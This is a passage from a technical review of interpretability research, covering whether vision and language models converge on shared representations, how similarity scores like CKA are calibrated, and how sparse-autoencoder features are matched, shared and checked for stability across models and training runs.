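Here n is the number of inputs, and P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two models' activations occupy. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.10 if P₁ and P₂ are both 100, and 0.39 if they are both 400. The chance score for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 and doesn't depend on width.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so scores would rise with size even if the models were no more alike.

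To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, so that the wolf's picture might go with the bus's caption, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.375.

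Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure that depends on the whole arrangement of the inputs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The researchers therefore proposed that models converge only on which inputs are neighbours, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours, but not vice versa.

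Shi, Han and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration itself might have removed the trend in CKA. After a shuffle, the highest chance score usually comes from the pair of layers with the most effective dimensions. That pair then determines the threshold, even if the genuine match was between two other layers with a much lower chance score. Suppose the best match scores 0.50 for a smaller model and 0.55 for a larger one, but the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.375 to 0.25, even though the best match has improved.

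They tested this on four families of language models, measuring how consistently CKA with vision models rose with the language model's size (1 means that it always rose, and −1 that it always fell):

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi, Han and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families.

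Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. They also predicted that LLaMA-1's trend would stay positive if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it fell to −0.88. The trends also depend on clipping extreme activation values before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, BLOOMZ's trend at mid depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the measure that had held up after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry, and the evidence for convergence in neighbours is weaker than it looked.

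### Neighbours, distances and fine detail

CKA covers all the inputs and uses distances, while neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores distances. For each model, it links the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the inputs are connected. This produces a minimum spanning tree, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the example of the four pictures, both trees link wolf to dog, dog to cat and cat to bus, so the score is 100%.

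The overlap between trees generally rose with capability, even after calibration. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its relative length differed between the models. This lowered the scores and flattened the trend for both trees and neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together much more than on how far apart they are. However, these weighted tests are very strict. At the middle setting, a 1% difference in length removes 63% of a link's weight, and a 10% difference removes nearly all of it.

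The trees may also add little, since tree overlap on these models mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but without an established trend in size.

Agreement about neighbours also depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between a vision model's and a language model's nearest neighbours (k = 10) and found it was 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and 0.008 with 15 million. With few pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle, which both models will pick. With millions, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while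 the language model picks a caption about the same make. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. They also found that alignment rises with the language model's ability, but that this rise levels off for recent models.

A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give with 15 million pictures. Shi, Han and colleagues add that the score falls at least partly because the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. But an explanation of a whole model has to get fine distinctions right as well as broad ones, so the score at close range matters.

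When Shi, Han and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. The drop was much smaller for models of the same kind. Overlap between two vision models typically fell by a little more than half, and overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting point hardly fell. So models can agree in fine detail, but the clearest case is between models with the same architecture and training data.

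### Why neighbours might agree when distances don't

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation that uses the picture of features as directions. In their model, an input has a short list of attributes, which is the same for every network, and an activation is

(directions × attributes present × their strengths) + noise

The direction and strength with which an attribute is represented depend on the network. Two inputs with many attributes in common will be close together in any good network, but how close depends on the strengths it has learned. An input would therefore have the same neighbours in different networks, but at different distances.

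Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several vision and language models and found that the sparse codes were often more alike across models than the original activations. Subtracting each model's average activation and normalising the lengths also consistently raised alignment, as expected if part of the difference between models is a fixed offset.

Their third result was that language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors for searching) agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise. Frequency may not be the whole cause, because rare words also differ from common ones in other ways, such as often being split into several tokens. If the pattern also holds for concepts,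 models agree least about rare concepts, which account for most of the features.

Agreement between models doesn't show what the attributes are, either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state appears whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or anything that looks like a dog. If two models have this state on exactly the same inputs, their similarity score will be perfect whichever of these it represents. Landau and Keren argue that deciding between the two requires knowing how the rest of the system uses the state.

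### Where language models agree

Most of these comparisons were between vision and language. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models with one another. It used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main results come from the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

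Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the first one where a simple classifier could predict better than chance, from its activations alone, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They infer that the models encode a problem similarly but produce their answers differently, so findings about early layers should carry over from one model to another better than findings about late ones. This would be a problem for a shared explanation, because the late layers determine what the model outputs. The size of the drop is uncertain, however, because Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the models diverge only in a few layers near the end.

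The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those at least ten solved. The two largest models showed a similar gap. This is surprising if models converge because they represent the same reality accurately. Usama and Chang suggest that on a hard problem a model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, spreads out over the whole text, so every model ends up with a similar average of it. They found a moderate correlation between attention spread and difficulty, but this doesn't establish what makes the models more alike.

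Mathematics showed the reverse, with similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers' explanation is that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They proposed this after seeing the result, but it could be tested on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

These are raw scores from a few hundred problems and thousands of dimensions, so chance must have inflated them. The hard and easy groups were about the same size (201 and 224 problems), so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that all 14 models solved, but that score means very little because, with only five inputs, the chance formula gives a value between 0.25 and 1 for any models.

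They also tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the relevant directions from the activations changed 5.5% of the answers in the larger of two tests. This suggests that many models can share information that contributes little to what they do. However, the classifier beat guessing by only about three percentage points, so there wasn't much information to delete.

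### The comparison with untrained models

Usama and Chang measured higher similarity between models with random weights than between trained models. The average CKA was 0.864 between two untrained models and 0.612 between two trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Chance would give a neighbour overlap of less than 0.01, so the width of the models can't fully explain the similarity.

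Untrained models probably score as similar because a random network still preserves much of the similarity between its inputs. Two prompts with the same format and many of the same words will produce similar activations in almost any transformer. Architecture also affects the scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four trained models and finds higher CKA among the three that read text in one direction than between any of them and the fourth, which reads in both directions. Neighbour overlap didn't show this difference.

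The baseline shows that a CKA of 0.6, or even 0.86, is not by itself evidence that two models have learned the same concepts. Anyone making that claim needs to compare the score with one for untrained models on the same inputs.

Trained models may share learned concepts even though their similarity score, 0.612, is lower than the 0.864 for models with random weights. Training may replace a similarity in how models represent a text's wording with a smaller similarity in how they represent its meaning, which would lower the total score. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure what the models learned. Usama and Chang say that training drives models apart, which is the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. But Huh and colleagues' main evidence was that stronger trained models are more alike than weaker ones, and that could be true even if both were less alike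 than models with random weights.

### A high score with a large unshared remainder

Even if future measurements settled all these disputes in favour of convergence, two frontier models with a CKA of 0.96 over a vast number of inputs might share only a fifth of their variance, so the score would not mean that the models were 96% the same.

Let each model have activations of 4,000 numbers, varying independently along 4,000 directions. Ten directions are strong, with a variance of 100 each, and the two models agree on them exactly. The other 3,990 are weak, with a variance of 1 each, and in these the two models are unrelated. With enough inputs to make chance negligible, the formula for CKA reduces to

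CKA = (sum of variance² over shared directions) ÷ (sum of variance² over all directions)

The ten strong directions, which the models share, contribute 10 × 100² = 100,000 and the weak ones contribute 3,990, so CKA is 100,000 ÷ 103,990, or 0.96. But the shared directions account for only 1,000 of the total variance of 4,990, so an explanation built only from them would leave an FVU of 0.80. CKA is high anyway because it squares the variances, which makes each strong direction count 10,000 times as much as a weak one instead of 100 times.

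In a more extreme example, two models share one direction of variance 900 and each has 8,100 unshared directions of variance 1. Their CKA is 0.99, although 90% of the variance is unshared. If the models instead share all the weak directions and differ in the strong one, CKA is 0.01, although they share 90% of the variance. So a low score, such as the 0.274 for late layers, doesn't prove that little is shared.

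Neighbour overlap has the same weakness in another form. Suppose two models represent the same 1,100 texts, 11 on each of 100 topics, and both keep the topics far apart. Every text's ten nearest neighbours are then the other ten on its topic, so with k = 10 the overlap is a perfect 1, even if the two models arrange the texts within each topic in unrelated ways. With k = 1 the overlap would fall to about 0.1, because a text's nearest neighbour in one model would have only a one-in-ten chance of also being its nearest neighbour in the other.

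A model could also store its rare facts, such as the founding year of a minor hacking contest, in the weak directions and the differences within a topic. A high similarity score shows that two models match on whatever dominates the measure, but it doesn't limit how much of each model is missing from the other.

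## Which features recur across models and training runs

A similarity score compares two models as wholes, so it doesn't identify which features they share. Researchers need feature dictionaries for that, and dictionaries trained separately are hard to compare. If a researcher trains one SAE on Llama and another on Qwen, the latents come out in an arbitrary order. Latent 8,319 in one doesn't correspond to latent 8,319 in the other, so the researcher has to look for matches afterwards.

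*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared four small language models from different developers. The researchers ran the same text through all four and paired each latent with the latent in another model's SAE whose activations correlated with it best. The median correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the two latents always rise and fall together. When they trained two SAEs on the same model and changed only the random starting point, the median was 0.77 rather than 1, so part of the mismatch between models comes from the SAEs.

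One way to deal with this is to train a single dictionary for several models at once, so that the latents correspond by design. The other is to train many dictionaries on one model and see which latents recur.

### One dictionary for several models

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, an early version of the shared dictionary that learns one sparse code for several sets of activations. People mostly use it to compare a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues built a universal SAE for vision models. For each batch of inputs, their method picks one model at random, encodes that model's activations, and reconstructs every model's activations from that code. SPARC selects the active latents using all the models' scores together.

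Ognev and colleagues extended these ideas to language models that split text into tokens differently. They studied Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, reading the activations about 85% of the way through each model.

The first step is to find places where all four models have read the same text. One model's tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". An alignment program tokenizes a passage with all four tokenizers and keeps lengthening the shortest window of text until the four windows contain the same characters. It then records each model's activation at the last token of its window. This produced about four million positions, and in 93% of them each window was a single token.

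Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation into 32,768 scores, one for every shared latent. The next step selects the 128 latents that will stay active. Adding up the four lists of scores wouldn't work, because typical activations in the four models differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and the largest would decide everything. In a trial that used the raw scores, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. The procedure therefore divides each list, a, by its own length before adding:

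total = a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖

It keeps the latents with the 128 highest totals. For example, suppose there are two models and three latents, and only one latent may be active. If the first model's scores are (6, 8, 0) and the second's are (0, 300, 400), the raw totals are (6, 308, 400), so the third latent would be selected even though its score in the first model is zero. Dividing each model's scores by the length of its score vector, 10 for the first and 500 for the second, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The totals are then (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the second latent is selected instead.

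Each model keeps its original scores for the selected latents, and its own decoder rebuilds its activation from them. Training also includes a cross-model loss, which requires Qwen's decoder to rebuild Qwen's activation from Llama's code after rescaling, and likewise for every other pair. This pushes each latent towards the same meaning in all four models.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model's scores determine all 128 latents. Without this, the dictionary would work properly only when all four models were run together. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, leaving it out lowered the explained variance for Gemma alone from 0.73 to 0.16.

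The table gives average results on new text. For SharedSAE and SPARC, each model's latents are selected using that model's own scores. The second column gives recovered loss against the stricter baseline, where the mean activation scores 0.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
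| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

Ognev and colleagues trained the three rival methods themselves, and none was originally meant for this task, so the lower rows may understate how well those methods can perform. The comparison with separate SAEs is more informative. SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs do, so using one list of latents for all four models reduces explained variance only slightly.

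However, the 96.6% is a share of the variance that separate SAEs explain, not of the total variance in the activations. The separate SAEs leave 16.9% of the total unexplained, and the shared one leaves 19.7%. Comparing the two kinds of dictionary can't show whether the models have this unexplained part in common, because neither kind describes it.

Recovered loss also misses some changes in a model's predictions. In one test, the researchers replaced a model's activation with a reconstruction from a different model's latents. This recovered 0.94 of the loss on average, only about 0.015 less than the model's own latents did. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from the original ones, rose from about 0.3 to between 0.45 and 0.65.

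Ognev and colleagues also measured how well the models could reconstruct activations using only the latents that all four selected. For each token, each model selected 128 latents, and on average 59 of these were shared by all four, compared with about three expected by chance. Using only those 59, the decoders explained 0.725 of the variance. Each model's own 59 strongest latents explained 0.746, so the shared latents are nearly as useful as the best set of that size. Adding each model's other 69 latents raised the figure from 0.725 to 0.803. On their own, those 69 reconstructed the activations worse than the mean did, so they are useful only in combination with the shared latents.

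This is good evidence for a common core that covers most of the variance in one layer. The core still leaves 27.5% of that variance unexplained, compared with 17% for separate SAEs, and the reported results are for variance rather than loss.

### How much of the agreement comes from training for it

The activations of SharedSAE's latents have a median correlation of 0.785 between models, compared with about 0.45 for separate SAEs. But SharedSAE's training rewards agreement, so the 0.785 figure doesn't measure how similar the models already were.

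In the smaller setup, Ognev and colleagues also trained a version without the cross-model loss. It reconstructed each model about as well, but the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. They also compared the 50 positions where each latent was most active in each model, and the median number shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. These drops give a rough idea of the effect of training on agreement, but they probably understate it, because even this version used the same selection of latents for all four models at every step, which itself encourages agreement.

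For most of these models, the encoder also has 67 million weights, which training can use to extract any information that the activation contains in a simple enough form. Among the rare latents that agreed perfectly across the four models were detectors for the words "free", "United" and "bar". A model's activation normally records the word the model has just processed, so it isn't surprising that a detector for "free" can be trained for all four, and this doesn't show that "free" is a natural unit in any of them.

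The researchers did find some more abstract latents. They tested for 13 families of concepts reported in earlier interpretability papers, using eight matched pairs of texts for each. Most candidate latents failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept. The six they describe that passed include one that responds to praise in both English and French, and one for words of conjecture such as "perhaps".

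Another experiment gives better evidence that the agreement isn't just a product of training. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and then fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth. When the first three models alone determined which latents were active, the fourth model's decoder still explained 94% to 96% as much variance as a separate SAE. The dictionary's way of dividing up the text therefore suited a model that had no influence on it. The latents also kept most of their agreement on Wikipedia articles, with a median correlation of 0.72, although the dictionary had been trained on a different collection of web pages.

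Latents that recognise the same thing in different models may not affect the models' output in the same way. To test this, the researchers strengthened matching latents in each model and listed the 30 tokens that each latent made more likely. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This understates the agreement, because a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. But strengthening the latents for month names never made any of the models write more about months. Those latents probably detect something in the text without much affecting what the model writes next.

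### Sharing the directions as well as the labels

SharedSAE gives the four models a common list of latents, but each latent has a different direction in each model. A researcher can therefore reuse each latent's label across the models. The description of the directions is no shorter, though, because the encoders and decoders contain 478 million numbers in total, as many as four separate SAEs would.

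In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) share a single SAE across models, not just the labels. They first translate every model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. The translation uses a pair of linear adapters for each model, one into the common space and one back, and a small network shared by all the models. Training rewards accurate translation, pulls translations of the same text together and pushes those of different texts apart. Once the common space is fixed, they train the SAE on it, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time.

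This is a much shorter description of several models. Each additional model needs a pair of adapters with 13 to 25 million numbers, compared with about 134 million for a SharedSAE encoder and decoder when the model's activations have 2,048 numbers.

The shared SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than SAEs trained on a single model. Replacing Qwen3-4B's activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.50 bits per token, compared with 0.09 bits for an SAE trained on Qwen3-4B alone. Across the five models tested, the shared SAE raised the loss two to six times as much as the separate SAEs did. Kim and colleagues describe the shared SAE as retaining 93.8% to 98.8% of the separate SAEs' utility, but those percentages use the lenient baseline of zeroing the whole activation, which raises Qwen's loss by almost 10 bits per token.

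Any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents on the same text. This agreement is even more a product of training than SharedSAE's, because the adapters learn to give the same text almost the same position in the common space, and a single SAE produces similar codes from nearly identical inputs. OLMo-2-7B, which the researchers added after training the SAE, agreed with the others just as well, but its adapter had learned to match their average position. The result does show that simple linear adapters can align these models on unseen text, which wouldn't work if the models organised their information in unrelated ways.

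The models were also a selected group. Kim and colleagues first fitted a linear map between each of nine candidate models and Llama-3.2-3B, then used the map to try to identify the matching text among 4,096 possibilities. This worked more than 98% of the time for four candidates and less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers excluded those five. The candidates split the same way when Qwen was the reference model.

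A failure on this screen doesn't prove that a model has different concepts. Ognev and colleagues included Gemma-3-1B without trouble after correcting for the size of its activations. For every pair of models they tested, their shared latents predicted one model's activations from the other's better than a plain linear map did. The five rejected models may share features with Llama that a linear map can't find. Still, the five that failed should also be counted in any argument for universal convergence based on the high agreement among the remaining models.

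A common space can also match texts almost perfectly while losing much of the information in a model's activations. After adaptation, the common space identified OLMo's matching texts more than 99% of the time, but translating OLMo's activations into the space and back kept only 73% of their variance, measured after rescaling all directions to roughly equal importance. This is probably because the common space has only 3,072 dimensions, 75% of the 4,096 in OLMo's activations.

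### Many dictionaries for one model

Before attributing a difference in features to a difference between two models, a researcher needs to know how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied this by training SAEs on Llama-3-8B, changing only the random starting point. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

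If most of a dictionary depends on its random initialization, a list of its latents isn't a list of the model's features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find which latents were reliable. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and all saw the same activations in the same order.

They compared latents by direction. Two latents count as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. The reappearance probability of a latent is then the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match:

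p = (number of other SAEs with a match) ÷ 95

A latent with a match in 76 of them has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The average probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this standard, 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest were in between.

These figures are much higher than the 30% for Llama-3-8B, but they aren't directly comparable because the models and SAEs differ, and Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test that matched the encoder as well as the decoder. The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly loose. Two random directions in GPT-2's activation space would almost never come that close, so the matches aren't accidental, but two latents can match when only about half of each one's squared length lies along the other's direction.

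Stable features were also more important. An average stable feature was active on 0.44% of tokens and an average unstable one on 0.18%. Given the number of each, about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token were stable and only about 3 were unstable. To compare them more fairly, the researchers removed N random stable features from the SAE's code and, separately, 4N unstable ones, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still lowered the explained variance and raised GPT-2's loss much more than removing the unstable ones, which hardly changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly.

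Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. Typical unstable features responded to fragments of spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to the phrase "so as to" or to words about peace and calm. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and such labels may not be reliable.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group almost disappeared. This makes stability a more convincing sign of learned structure than Usama and Chang's similarity scores, which were higher for untrained models than for trained ones. However, the procedure compares dictionaries for one model, so a stable feature is one that SAEs reliably find in GPT-2, and another language model might lack it.

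Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The table shows some results for the same layer of GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest scores, a ReLU SAE penalizes activity, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
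| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

Within the TopK group, allowing more active latents explains more of the variance but makes the features less stable. This is a problem for covering a whole model with reliable features, because the extra coverage comes partly from features that another run wouldn't find. The JumpReLU result suggests that a better method can avoid some of this conflict between coverage and stability. Longer training also helps, but the share of unstable features in the main setup levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

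### Unstable features in a stable region

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Suppose two people draw square grids on the same sheet of paper, with the lines at different angles. None of their axes match, but either grid can locate any point on the sheet.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different starting points recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each latent for the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. The SAEs located the plane but divided it in different ways.

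Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The stable features effectively spanned 80% of its 768 dimensions, while the unstable ones spanned only 59% to 65%. Unstable features from different SAEs also occupied similar regions. This overlap is weak evidence on its own, because regions this large overlap a good deal by chance. But a simple classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on another SAE, so unstable features must tend to lie in a recognisable part of the space.

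This is more encouraging for the claim that SAEs find real structure than for the hope that people can read it. A region of about 450 dimensions is shorter to specify than 1,600 separate directions within it, but it doesn't come divided into parts that a person could name. If no set of axes is better than any other, a label for an unstable latent describes one arbitrary choice of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues add that their artificial example shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

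### Training data and crowded neighbourhoods

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token run on reconstruction, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict one-to-one test. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

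More data therefore keeps improving agreement long after it has stopped improving the reconstruction much. Two dictionaries can also reconstruct the same activations about equally well while sharing almost no features, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs will agree in the limit of unlimited data, assuming there is a single best set of features to find. That assumption fails if the model contains regions like the sheet of paper, and more data cannot make it hold.

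Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability that are visible in a single run. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. With 64 active latents, 64% of the features were stable after a billion tokens. With 256, only 3% were, and most of the latents had stopped activating. A code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse for this model, because its activations have only 512 dimensions.

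The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, which is its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time. How often a feature is active identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, and six simple measurements combined identify it 87% of the time.

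Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable than crowded ones, because every SAE seemed likely to be forced to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. Crowded features might only appear stable because a feature with many neighbours is more likely to have a close enough match in the other dictionary, so the researchers compared when the features were active. Matched features were active on mostly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less, so the matches seem genuine.

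It is unclear why crowded features are more stable. Perhaps important subjects need many closely related features, so every SAE devotes a large part of its dictionary to them. The finding that unstable features share a smaller region doesn't necessarily conflict with their being less crowded, because 1,600 directions can spread out within 450 dimensions without any two being especially close.

### The size of the common core

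If stable features carry most of the signal, a compact account of a model could start with them. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of such features by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same amount of training. So the recurring features are enough for a good average reconstruction, though the further training made some of them less stable again.

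Such a core is still fairly large. The GPT-2 layer has about 8,500 stable features, and labelling each in ten words would take 85,000 words. SharedSAE has 10,776 latents that all four models use on at least one token in a thousand. Labelling those would take about 108,000 words, the length of a long novel, for a single layer. A dictionary with a million latents would need ten million words, but part of the difference comes from studying small models with small dictionaries. The number of concepts is also lower than the number of latents, because some latents are duplicates, such as SharedSAE's two for the word "United".

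The core also leaves out many latents that matter only occasionally. Besides those 10,776, SharedSAE has 19,190 latents that no model uses on more than one token in a thousand. Together, they could account for up to 19 of the 128 latents active on an average token, so a person who had learned only the common latents might encounter unfamiliar ones at almost every word.

The evidence of sharing is weakest among these rare latents. The activations of 925 SharedSAE latents had almost no correlation across models. Models typically selected these latents 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for latents whose activations agreed well. Small samples exaggerate differences between models, so rare features may still be shared. Of 1,397 latents that seemed to belong to a single model after 20,000 tokens, only 305 still did after 100,000. The rest turned out to be shared or too rare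 to classify.

Like FVU, average loss can't show whether leaving out the rare latents is safe. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 10 bits, which makes the right answer about a thousand times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits, which is too small for this kind of masking experiment to detect. Lim and colleagues' predictor doesn't help with such cases either, because they excluded features active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens.

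How these results carry over to large models is also uncertain. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the models in SharedSAE have between one and two billion parameters. Gerasimov and colleagues found both stable and unstable features in Gemma-2 and Pythia models too, so the division isn't peculiar to GPT-2. But a frontier model probably needs a much larger dictionary, with many more rare latents, and an SAE has few examples to learn each rare latent from. In a run of a billion tokens, an average stable feature of GPT-2 is active about 4.4 million times, while a feature that appears once in a million tokens is active only a thousand times. If agreement between runs depends on data as strongly as Ghosh and colleagues found, the stable share of a frontier model's dictionary could be much lower than GPT-2's, unless the training data grows with the dictionary.

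## Whether people can read what models share

The tests that match features across models don't involve a person. If latents in four models are active on the same 500 tokens, they match perfectly, even if nobody can work out what those tokens have in common. A latent for the word "free" is easy to understand even if only one model has it. Whether models share a latent and whether people can understand it therefore need separate tests. The second is harder to test because an SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, too many to study by hand.

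### How a latent gets its label

Researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They show it passages in which a latent is active, often the ones where it is most active, and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. A label might be "words about rain".

They then score the label by checking how well it predicts the latent's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model reads the label and some text and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. If the latent's activity on the four words "The heavy rain stopped" is 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10 and 2, the correlation is 0.98,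 so the label is very good on this sentence.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use one of two tests that take less. In detection, the language model reads the label and picks out the passages in which the latent is active. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model decides whether those tokens should activate the latent.

The reader in all three tests is a language model. A label full of biochemical terms could score well because the model can interpret them, though most people couldn't use the label to predict anything.

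A latent can also match its label in one respect but not another. It is specific to a concept if it is active only when the concept is present, and sensitive to the concept if it is active whenever the concept is present. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are about rain. A latent that is active on 20 of those passages and nowhere else is perfectly specific to rain but only 20% sensitive. A latent that is active on all 100, and also on 300 passages about snow and wind, is perfectly sensitive to rain but not very specific to it.

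A detection test will catch the latent that responds to snow and wind, because the label "rain" fits only a quarter of the passages that activate it. But the test may miss the other latent's low sensitivity. If it uses 50 passages that activate that latent and 50 chosen at random from the 9,980 that don't, the second group will contain 0.4 passages about rain on average. The label will look almost perfect, although the latent doesn't activate on 80% of the passages about rain.

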